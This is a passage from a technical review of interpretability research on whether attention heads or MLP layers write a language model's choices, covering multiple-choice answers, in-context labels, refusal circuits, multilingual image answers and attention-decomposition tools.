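### The dispute over "correct answer" features

The option-routing feature resembles the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues found on option B in the World War II question. The heads that read these features tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

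To test whether the features guide the heads, the researchers changed the features only where the heads' keys read them. They suppressed "correct answer" on the tokens of option B and, in two further versions, added it to option A or option C. These changes shifted the model's answer. The persuasion study used the same kind of intervention, but here the feature has a label that people can understand. The evidence comes from one question, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but not how often it does.

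A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, objects that this can't be the general explanation. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the tokens of "1945" can't carry a "correct answer" feature, because information flows only forward and the question hasn't appeared yet. The same problem arises when the options depend on each other. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the tokens of the first option can't carry the feature, because whether that option is correct depends on the second.

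Models can often answer such prompts anyway. The post compares the two orders in three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question where it scored at least 90% both ways. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, got 98.6% of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Nearly the same heads supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer in both orders, and the top heads ranked the same. If the models use one mechanism for both orders, it can't rely on "correct answer" features stored on the options.

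The author acknowledges that the experiments cover only Llama 3 models and that a list of heads is an incomplete description of a mechanism. The author also acknowledges that a circuit using "correct answer" features might work through indirect effects or use the same heads as the options-first circuit, and that these features might help in some cases without being the main mechanism.

The point about indirect effects seems especially important. A ranking by direct effect finds the heads that write the letter, and these could be the same in both orders even if different components determine which letter they write. Chinchilla's main content gatherer matters mostly through its effect on later heads, and a decision head in the middle of the model might likewise rank low by direct effect.

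The choice of test cases may also favor the objection. Some models did much worse when the options came first. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one type of question, and the 70B Instruct model fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on another. A "correct answer" feature on the options could have its largest effect in cases like these, but the 90% requirement excludes them. The drops may have other causes, such as the unfamiliar format.

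The objection is compatible with copying. Its evidence is a list of heads that write the correct answer, and some of them attend to the correct option's letter or to the line break after it, much as in the other studies. It is still unclear what guides these heads to the correct option. A mark on the options can guide them if the question comes first, but if the options come first, the guidance has to come from the question's tokens, which can attend back to the options, or from the query at the last position. A model may well use both routes and pass the result to the same copying heads. Repeating the option-routing experiment on options-first prompts would help to settle this, because the feature should then stop predicting which option the heads attend to.

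### Choosing a label from examples

Multiple-choice prompts require a model both to find the right answer and to name its label. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, allows a cleaner test of how it names the label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models lists of short sentences with made-up labels and had them label a new sentence. For instance, complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". The model couldn't have learned these meanings in training, so it has to get the label from the prompt.

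The three models studied, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, have three to four billion parameters. In all three, heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence (such as "complaint") onto the label token that follows it. In Qwen, about 90 heads in the upper layers, called readers, attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them.

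Two experiments separate finding the label from copying it. When the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the change in the answer came through the values that heads read at the label tokens. In Qwen, the values in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of it. When the researchers replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class, the change came mainly through the keys, which carried 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. A margin of 1 nat means the model gives the correct label about 2.7 times the probability of the other one.) The attention account predicts this split between keys and values.

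Attention also determines whether the model copies a label. If no label appears twice, Qwen's readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no particular label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 96% of the time with six.

The effect was much less concentrated in a few heads than in the persuasion study. Removing any one of Qwen's readers lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao explain this by the strength of the heads' outputs. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. The step that represents the new sentence's class was more concentrated. Patching two heads there produced 40% of the change caused by replacing that sentence with one of the other class.

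### Are the heads enough?

For Qwen, the direct contributions appear to strongly support the attention explanation. On prompts with 12 examples, the average margin for the correct label was 0.68 nats. Heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, and heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed another 0.14. The late MLP layers contributed -0.11, partly because they favored whichever label the prompt had used most often.

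The late MLP layers play a larger role in total effects. Gao and Gao took pairs of prompts that differed in the class of one example sentence and patched the outputs of 20 readers from one prompt into the other. They repeated the patch with the inputs to the late heads held fixed, and again with the inputs to both the late heads and the late MLP layers held fixed. The table shows the change in the margin, in nats, for prompts whose labels are rare words.

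| Model | Readers patched | Late heads held | Late heads and MLP layers held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | -1.08 | -0.81 | -0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | -2.16 | -1.38 | -0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.86 | -1.02 | -1.09 |

In Qwen, about a quarter of the readers' effect passed through the late heads and about 40% through the late MLP layers, and the rest went straight to the output. SmolLM3 also used all three routes. These two models behave like Model D, in which a head writes part of the answer and MLP features amplify it. In Llama, holding the later layers fixed didn't reduce the effect at all, which fits Model A, in which the head writes the answer by itself. The exact shares depend on the order of the steps, because anything that MLP layers do with the late heads' output counts towards the late heads.

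Qwen's late MLP layers pass on much of the readers' signal, yet they oppose the answer overall. The two measurements used different prompts, which may explain some of this. But the results are also compatible, because an MLP layer responds to everything in the residual stream. It can amplify what the readers write while other inputs push its output more strongly against the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the identified heads were sufficient on their own. At the last position, they kept 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with outputs from a different prompt that used the same labels. The model kept 0.27 of its 0.55-nat margin for symbol-like labels such as "foo", and 0.67 of 1.14 nats for rare words. With a random set of heads, it kept little or none of the margin. With 189 heads, the margin was higher than in the intact model, because the replaced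 heads had, on balance, pushed the model away from the correct label.

The researchers left the late MLP layers in place in this test, so it doesn't show that heads are sufficient by themselves. They also set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand, with no MLP layers, and it chose the correct label with a margin of 0.83 nats when labels repeated. This shows that heads can be sufficient in principle, but the transformer's input already contained the class of each sentence. A real model first has to recognize that "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is a complaint, and MLP layers may well do much of that.

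The heads also explain less of the choice when the labels have meanings of their own. Gao and Gao used "animal" and "food" as labels for sentences about animals and food, then swapped the labels. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ is the part that follows the words' meanings, the margin is $R + P$ with the natural labels and $R - P$ with the swapped ones. Averaged over several such tasks, Qwen's margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. The identified heads account for $R$ but not for $P$, which is nearly half of the margin with the natural labels. Removing the MLP layers before the late ones reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with the natural labels and by 1.1 with the symbol-like ones, so MLP layers seem to supply much of $P$.

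## The case that late MLP layers write the choice

The MLP account is most convincing when a model has to produce a word that isn't in its prompt. A head can copy "B" from a list of options, but it has nothing to copy when the model begins a refusal with "Sorry" or when it names a shape in a picture in French. The model has to turn the information in the prompt into a new word, and several experiments suggest that MLP layers do much of this. But in the same experiments, attention heads supply the information that the MLP layers use, so in the strongest version of the MLP account, heads bring information to the last position and MLP layers then turn it into output.

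The idea behind the second step goes back to 2020 work by Geva and colleagues on MLP units that promote particular tokens. Later studies change what MLP layers write and check whether the output changes.

### "Say X" features

The clearest candidates for features that write a choice appear in attribution graphs, diagrams of how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that late layers often contain features that promote one token or a few closely related ones. They call these "say X" features, as in "say B".

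One of their graphs shows how an 18-layer model completes an acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model wrote "DAG". Heads carried information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the last position, where it activated features for each word's first letter, such as "say _A" for an A in second place. These features fed into "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which raised the score of "DAG", which isn't in the prompt.

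To test the graph, the researchers flipped the sign of some features and measured how the others changed. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" features. In another test, they suppressed the "Analytics" features over a growing range of layers and didn't let other MLP features within that range respond. The effect on "DAG" shrank as the range grew to cover the "say" features, which are in layer 13 and above. This suggests that the "Analytics" features normally affect the output largely through the "say" features.

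In the graph, heads also raised the score of "DAG" directly, through paths that don't include any MLP feature. The graph doesn't show why the heads attend where they do. "National" had little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attend.

A label like "say B" describes what a feature promotes, not why it became active. Researchers assign these labels partly by looking at the tokens a feature promotes, so a model that answers "B" may well have such a feature active whatever led it to B. Finding one is weak evidence that the feature determined the choice. Some output features don't distinguish between the likely answers. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found "say a sport" features that raised the scores of both basketball and football.

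Another worry, raised by Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, is that the transcoder may have created the feature. This may be less of a problem in late layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, across nine transcoders, features matching a single MLP neuron were rare in early layers but common in late ones. In late layers, they were about as common among the 10 most influential features at each token as among the top 100. So a late "say X" feature is more likely than most to correspond to something in the MLP layer itself.

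### Measuring what writes a refusal

The most detailed evidence for the MLP account comes from refusals. When a user asks for something harmful, the model must choose between refusing and complying, and the first words of its reply usually show which it chose. Weng and colleagues measured how much attention heads and MLP layers each push the model towards refusing.

They began with a score for how strongly the residual stream favors refusal at any point in the model. They took the vector $x$ at the last position before the reply and computed the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. They then compared two short lists of tokens:

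$$E(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

Here $z_r(x)$ is the logit of token $r$. The refusal list $R$ has eight tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance list $C$ has eight others, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The refusal writing score of an MLP layer is the change in $E$ when the layer adds its output:

$$W_{\text{MLP}} = E(x_{\text{after}}) - E(x_{\text{before}})$$

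The heads in a layer get a joint score in the same way. Each score is the change in $E$ from one state to the next, so the scores for all layers add up to the total change in $E$ from the start of the model to the end.

A layer that pushed towards refusal on every prompt wouldn't be responding to harm. Weng and colleagues therefore paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless request of similar wording, and subtracted a layer's average score on the harmless requests from its average on the harmful ones. An MLP layer that raised $E$ by 3 on harmful requests and by 0.5 on harmless ones would get a net score of 2.5.

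They applied this measure to 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, post-trained to be a helpful and safe assistant. In all 18 instruct models, the MLP layers wrote more net refusal than the heads. Post-training increased the net refusal written by the MLP layers in all 18 pairs, but increased that written by the heads in only 12.

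The heads' contributions also canceled each other out more than the MLP layers' did. In the instruct models, the negative contributions were about a third the size of the positive ones for the MLP layers and 1.2 times their size for the heads, so the heads' net contribution was slightly against refusal by this measure.

Post-training also seemed to move the writing to later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23.01% of the MLP layers' positive writing in the base models and 63.86% in the instruct models. In six models that can reason before they answer, the MLP layers wrote little refusal during the reasoning. Their net score then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the visible answer. With reasoning turned off, it was 13.94 at that point, compared with -1.47 for the heads.

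To study how models recognize harm, Weng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a layer's output. In all 36 models, the classifiers did better on average with the outputs of attention heads than with those of MLP layers, and the gap was largest in early layers. The classifiers worked well even in base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve them. So the models could already tell that a request was harmful before post-training, which mainly strengthened the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

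### Cutting the path from attention to MLP layers

A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Weng and colleagues also tested whether the heads' output affects refusal through the MLP layers. For each model, they chose in advance a group of attention layers whose outputs distinguished harmful from harmless requests especially well, and the first run of MLP layers after these that consistently wrote refusal.

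They then ran a harmless prompt three times, intervening only at the last position before the reply:

1. In the clean run, they changed nothing.
2. In the patched run, they replaced the outputs of the chosen attention layers with outputs from the matching harmful prompt.
3. In the restored run, they repeated this patch but reset the chosen MLP layers to their outputs from the clean run.

If the patch changes $E$ by $T$, and restoring the MLP layers removes $B$ of that change, the blocked share is $B/T$. For example, if the patch raises $E$ from 0 to 10 and $E$ is 3 in the restored run, the MLP layers account for 70% of the effect. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, patching harmful prompts with outputs from harmless ones. The table shows the blocked shares for three models with reasoning turned off. It also shows the shares for MLP layers that the researchers picked at random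 from those after the patched attention layers.

| Model | Prompt that received the patch | Chosen MLP layers restored | Random MLP layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmful | 87% | 84% |

Patching harmful prompts had no clear effect in Llama, so there was nothing to block. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the chosen MLP layers blocked only 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other. The MLP layers' share of the effect therefore varies a lot, even between models from the same developer.

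The attention patch also changed two models' actual replies. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests in the clean run, 58 after the patch, and 16 once the researchers restored the MLP layers. Qwen3-8B went from 11 refusals to 39 and back down to 14. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 harmless requests both before and after the patch. With reasoning turned on, the patch barely changed how often any of the models refused harmless requests.

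Restoring any later component might undo some of the patch, so Weng and colleagues compared MLP layers with attention heads in the same layers. They chose the layers using half of the prompt pairs and tested them on the other half. Restoring the MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the patch's effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring the attention outputs removed 19.2% in Gemma and increased the effect in the other two models. This is good evidence that the heads influence refusal mainly through MLP layers rather than later heads, at least in the layers tested.

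These results look most like Model D in the earlier toy example, in which MLP features amplify what a head writes. Several MLP layers are probably involved, because when the researchers patched the attention output of a single layer, the final refusal score changed but the MLP layer directly after it responded only weakly.

### Are the important MLP layers late?

The path-cutting test is much better evidence for the role of MLP layers in general than for the role of late ones. In Gemma, the random layers blocked nearly as much of the effect as the chosen ones. Overlap between the groups weakens this comparison, since one of Gemma's four random layers was also in the chosen group, as were three of Llama's five. Still, the result suggests that many different sets of MLP layers can carry the effect.

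In all three models, the chosen MLP layers came before the last quarter. Counting from zero, they were layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama, 21 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma. The random layers in Qwen3-8B were all in the last quarter, and they blocked less than half as much as the chosen ones. They were only three of the nine layers in that quarter, and all nine together might block far more. But the result gives no reason to think that the latest layers matter most.

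Restoring a middle MLP layer can also change the outputs of later heads and MLP layers, because they take the restored output as input. The blocked share therefore measures how much of the effect depends on the chosen layers in any way, not how much refusal they write directly.

The evidence for late writing comes mostly from the refusal writing score, which has problems. In the main comparison, the base and instruct models received differently formatted prompts. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six pairs, giving both models in each pair identical input, and MLP writing again increased in every pair. But the share of that writing done by the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs. It rose from 21% to 61% in Gemma-3-12B, for example, but fell from 25% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. So the shift towards late layers seems to depend partly on the chat format.

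The score may also favor late layers because it treats every intermediate state as if it were the model's final state. It therefore detects refusal only once the residual stream expresses it as output words. If an earlier layer determined that the model would refuse, and later layers converted that decision into "Sorry", the score would attribute most of the refusal to the later layers.

The choice of words also matters, because "I" begins many refusals but can begin a helpful reply too. Weng and colleagues tried three other pairs of word lists on three models. They built two of the pairs from words that distinguished the models' own refusals from their other replies. The MLP layers still wrote more than the heads in 11 of 12 combinations of model and word list. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longest of the new lists, where the heads scored 7.73 and the MLP layers 7.16. With the original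 words, the same model had scored -1.94 for the heads and 16.73 for the MLP layers. The overall pattern holds up well, but the size of the gap in a single model can depend heavily on the list.

Other work on refusal gives heads a larger role. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes heads that attend to the harmful words in a request and others that write a refusal signal during the reply. It identifies the second kind by how closely a head's output aligns with a refusal-associated direction in the residual stream. Heads like these could exist even if MLP layers write most of the signal, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

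*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which presents a method for editing refusal, gives mixed support for the claim that late MLP layers write the choice. It searched the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the weights most involved in refusal and found them mainly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. The final-layer weights would fit the claim if they commit the model to refusing. The early layers presumably do something else, such as helping to represent the request. Because the search covered only MLP weights, it can't show whether attention heads matter more.

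### Turning a concept into a word

Late MLP layers have a clearer role in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the study of models that take images as well as text. The study tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model, on pictures of colored shapes with questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. The model always named the right shape in the language of the question.

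A group of 32 heads, which the researchers call gaze heads, reads the relevant part of the image. Their output hardly depends on the language of the question. The cosine similarity of their combined outputs was 0.95 for the same image with questions in two different languages, compared with 0.50 for different images with questions in the same language. When the researchers converted these outputs into words, the top word was always the English or Chinese name of the shape, even when the question was in German or French.

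The researchers then patched in the gaze heads' outputs from a question asked in another language about a different image. The model named the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed language. Patching the outputs of a separate group of 16 language heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Some other part of the model therefore has to combine the shape with the language.

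The researchers patched the language heads again while holding other components at their original outputs. They also ran the test on pictures of everyday objects. The table shows how often the answer still changed language.

| Components held at their original outputs | Colored shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| MLP layers 33–35 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| MLP layers 28–32 | 10.7% | 4.4% |
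| Other attention heads in layers 33–35 | 91.3% | 79.7% |

Layers 33 to 35 are the last three, so this is strong evidence that late MLP layers write the word. But holding layers 28 to 32 was nearly as effective. The two groups can't each be responsible for almost all of the change if their contributions are additive. They may work in sequence, or the model may need both to rank the new word above the old one.

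The MLP layers can also translate words that never came from the image. For questions in German, French and Chinese, the researchers added the output direction of an unrelated English noun to the residual stream at layer 26. The model gave that noun in the language of the question 74.6% of the time, and in English only 4.6% of the time. When they added the direction after the language heads had acted, the model usually gave the English word. So the last layers seem to translate whatever concept is in the residual stream before the language heads act.

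The language heads aren't the only source of information about language. Setting their outputs to zero turned 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French answers into English, but no Chinese ones. The last position carries a trace of the language from early in the model, and this trace is enough to keep Chinese answers in Chinese. To turn most of them into English, the researchers had to disable another 64 heads. An MLP layer can therefore use information that doesn't come from the heads under study, and a researcher who patches only those heads can easily miss this.

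This division of labor doesn't appear at every model size. The results for a 4-billion-parameter version were similar to those for the larger model. But in a 2-billion-parameter version, patching the language heads changed the language alone in 23.7% of cases, and in 55.7% the model copied the other prompt's word. The researchers conclude that the smallest model doesn't separate concepts from languages.

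In the 8-billion-parameter model, the late MLP layers determine whether the answer is "circle" or "cercle". The gaze heads determine whether it's a circle or a star, and they do so before the last MLP layers write anything. A researcher who looked only at which component raised the score of "cercle" could easily credit the late MLP layers with choosing the shape too.

### Changing the question partway through the model

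In the shape task, heads supply both the concept and the language. Variengien and Winsor found a similar dependence when the answer is already in the prompt, using a method they call request patching. They ran a model on two prompts, each with its own story and question. At a chosen layer, they took the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt and put it into the run on the second.

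In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer. When patched at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. For example, if the first prompt asked for a character's name and the second story was about Christopher, the model said "Christopher".

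So in the middle of the model, the last position holds the question but not yet the answer. The name appears only in the second story, and only attention heads can move it to the last position. A late MLP layer can therefore help to write "Christopher" only after heads in the second half of the model have moved the name there.

The same pattern appeared in other models. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including translation and coding, and kept the 106 model-task pairs in which the model could do the task reliably. In 98 of these, request patching at the best layer gave the expected answer at least 70% of its normal probability. The patching also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, which suggests that the patched vector represents the question's meaning and not its position.

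Request patching also helps show what the late MLP layers use. When Variengien and Winsor forced only the heads' attention patterns in Pythia-2.8b, the late MLP layers contributed less to the answer than normal. With request patching, which also replaces the question held at the last position, the MLP layers' direct effects were within 5% of normal.

The late MLP layers therefore seem to respond to the question as well as to the name the heads copy. If they only amplified that name, forcing the attention should have been nearly enough. This supports the MLP account because it suggests that late MLP layers check or combine information instead of just passing it on. But the detailed comparison covers only one model and one type of question.

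Variengien and Winsor also used the method to correct wrong answers. They added text to a story, which led Pythia-12b to name the wrong city and cut its accuracy to 15.5%. They then replaced the residual stream at a middle layer with one from a single trusted prompt that asked the same question, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. They didn't edit the late MLP layers directly, so those layers could evidently help produce the right city once the last position held the right question.

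### A case where attention has the larger effect

Attention can have a larger effect than the MLP layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes patching the outputs of attention and MLP layers at the end of the prompt in a classification task. The largest effect was 0.308 for attention, at layer 24, and 0.131 for MLP layers, at layer 27. The researchers conclude that the MLP layers reinforce a decision that attention has already written.

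That conclusion may understate the role of the MLP layers. Patching attention at layer 24 can change the outputs of all later MLP layers, including those at layers 27, 28 and 31, which had significant effects when the researchers patched them directly. Some of the 0.308 effect could therefore pass through them. Repeating the attention patch with the later MLP outputs held fixed, as in the refusal study, would show how much.

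## Describing attention heads in terms of features

Attention heads and MLP layers can both write features, so researchers can describe a head in terms of features too. The head attends from tokens where one feature is active to tokens where another is active, and writes a third feature. Part of the disagreement between the attention and MLP accounts arises because the most popular tools describe only the MLP layers in terms of features.

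### What transcoder graphs leave out

Attribution graphs built from transcoders tend to favor the MLP account because most of their nodes are MLP features and none are heads. Heads appear only inside the edges, each of which sums what one feature sends to another through all routes. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues explain that the edge from a word to the "say" feature for its first letter represents heads writing a signal that MLP layers then amplify. The graph has a labeled node for the MLP feature but not for the heads.

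The graphs also freeze every attention pattern at its value on the prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so a feature's inputs add up exactly. But it leaves out any influence a feature has by changing where a head attends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limit for its own graphs.

Freezing the attention pattern can hide the feature that causes the model's preference. The head in the earlier example has attention scores of 2 for option B and 0 for option A, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If each unit of weight adds 1 to the corresponding letter's logit, the logit difference is 0.76. Suppose the score of 2 comes entirely from a "correct answer" feature on option B. Without that feature, both weights would be 0.5 and the model would have no preference. But because the attention pattern is frozen, the graph attributes the whole 0.76 to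 the letters and nothing to the "correct answer" feature.

### Splitting an attention score into features

The QK attributions that Kamath and colleagues used on the World War II question fill this gap. They start from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which express each token's vector as a sum of features plus a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Let $z_a$ be the activation of feature $a$ and $d_a$ its direction. A head's score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

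$$r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j = \sum_a \sum_b z_a^{(i)} z_b^{(j)}\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $i$ is the position that attends (the query side) and $j$ is the position it attends to (the key side). With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank the pairs by size and read the largest ones.

They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. For an edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

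$$\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\; z_s z_t\; d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{(h)} d_s$$

A head therefore contributes much only if it both attends to the right token and converts feature $s$ into feature $t$. If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.88 and a conversion strength of 2 contributes 1.76, while a head with a weight of 0.1 and a strength of 5 contributes only 0.5.

The full edge is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a residual part, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. This split is directly relevant to the dispute, especially for edges within the last position. If a "B" feature there feeds a "say B" feature mainly through the MLP part, the MLP layer did that step. For an edge from another token, some head must have moved the information from that token, regardless of how it was processed afterwards.

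The formula works only between neighboring layers. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with that distance. With 32 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one head or skip them all at each layer, so it has 33³ = 35,937 possible routes across three layers, even before counting the tokens it might visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting features at every layer, but the MLP part of each edge is then no longer linear, so it may hold only for the prompt under study.

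### Matching by meaning

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku output "Sally" after an "Aunt Sally" prompt like the one used earlier to introduce induction heads. The transcoder graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally", but it didn't show why the heads attended to that token.

The QK attributions suggest that the heads attended to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test the latter, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where the relevant heads' QK circuits read them. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

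Earlier heads, which attended from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". The two-step process resembles a standard induction head, but it uses the meaning of the words as well as their identity.

The same heads can make several matches at once. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ended at the second "Mary", the heads matched "Mary" with "token after Mary" and separately matched the aunt-or-uncle features on the query and key sides. The two kinds of match interacted little, so a single pair of query and key directions couldn't describe these heads.

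*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes a head that does something similar with rhyme. At the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, turning a "current token is a line break" feature into a "say line break" feature. So a head can write a "say X" feature without using an MLP layer.

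### Heads that do more than copy

In another example, Haiku completed the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). The transcoder graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features on the query side of these heads, the prediction of "grand" fell sharply, and the model began to predict "petit" and similar words, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

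This weakens one argument for the MLP account. A head can't copy a word that isn't in the prompt, but its OV circuit can convert one concept into another while moving the information. These heads seem to have converted "small" into "large". MLP layers may still have been needed to turn the concept of largeness into the French word, much as late MLP layers did with shape names in the study of image questions.

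Heads can also compare two things. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another that did so when they didn't match. The first group wrote a "plausible properties" feature and the second a "discordant statements" feature, and these features led to the answer. The researchers then flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No" by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in only the inputs to the heads' queries.

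There was no clear evidence that the model first worked out the color of a banana and then compared it with the color in the question. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Heads are poor at combining information once their attention weights are set, but they set those weights by comparing two tokens, and much of the decision about the banana appears to happen in that comparison.

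### Limits of QK attributions

A head's attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare. A feature pair that adds 5 to the scores of both A and B would therefore be near the top of both lists without affecting which one the head attends to more. Kamath and colleagues can inspect every position, including pairs that lower a score, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Looking at one pair of tokens at a time would miss this rule.

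Position causes a further problem. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which adjust the comparison between two tokens according to their positions, so part of the score doesn't come from the residual stream. The analysis of the "Aunt Sally" prompt ignored this, although "Sally" should attend to the nearest title if a story mentions several titled names. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a method that accounts for both competition between positions and rotary embeddings. The paper applied it to sentences like the one about Mary and John in three models, and found no single circuit for the task, since the components involved changed systematically with the structure of the prompt.

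Reconstruction errors are harder to fix. Whatever the autoencoders fail to capture goes into unlabeled error terms, and these terms hid where the "correct answer" features in the World War II question came from. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the part of the relationship between queries and keys that comes from a match in one chosen property, such as a semantic category, and finds the few dimensions that carry it. This method doesn't start from autoencoder features, but the researcher has to think of the property first.

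Even a good explanation of one example may not give a general rule. Haiku splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second part to the first. The QK attributions for individual years suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

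### Replacing the attention layer

Some researchers train an interpretable replacement for the attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, instead of explaining the original heads. They do this partly because a behavior may be spread over several heads, and a single head may contribute to several unrelated behaviors.

*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multitoken transcoders. Each feature has three parts: an encoder that detects something at an earlier token, a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns that moves the activation to a later token, and a decoder that writes the result there. The researchers trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the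 same accuracy. This is moderate evidence that real attention behaviors often span several heads.

Multitoken transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to model the patterns separately, using pairs of query and key features that interact only with each other. In almost every version, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and it had difficulty reproducing the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features.

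Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 small ones, of which only 128 are active at any token. Each small head can write in only one direction, so a researcher can label what it writes much as they would label an MLP feature. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the researchers compared how well an automated method could explain Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa did better in six comparisons, did worse in three, and tied in 15.

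One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its query side responds to the current token, such as "thank", and its key side responds to a "you" that followed the same token earlier in the text. The head then writes a "say 'you'" feature. This behavior was split almost equally between two of the original heads, and He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. A researcher who patched only one of the two heads could easily underestimate how much attention contributes to the model's prediction of "you".

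Giving each head one output direction can divide one behavior into too many pieces. Copying is arguably a single operation that works for any word, but this design needs a separate head for "you", another for surnames and so on. Lorsa's attention patterns also aren't simply copies of the original model's, so Lorsa, like a transcoder, might produce the right output through a different mechanism from the model's.

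Lorsa can at least give attention layers nodes in a graph, as transcoders do for MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of the model Qwen3-1.7B that contain both transcoder features and Lorsa heads, so a head that writes "say B" has its own node. For each Lorsa head, the site also lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

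### Training a model to attend less

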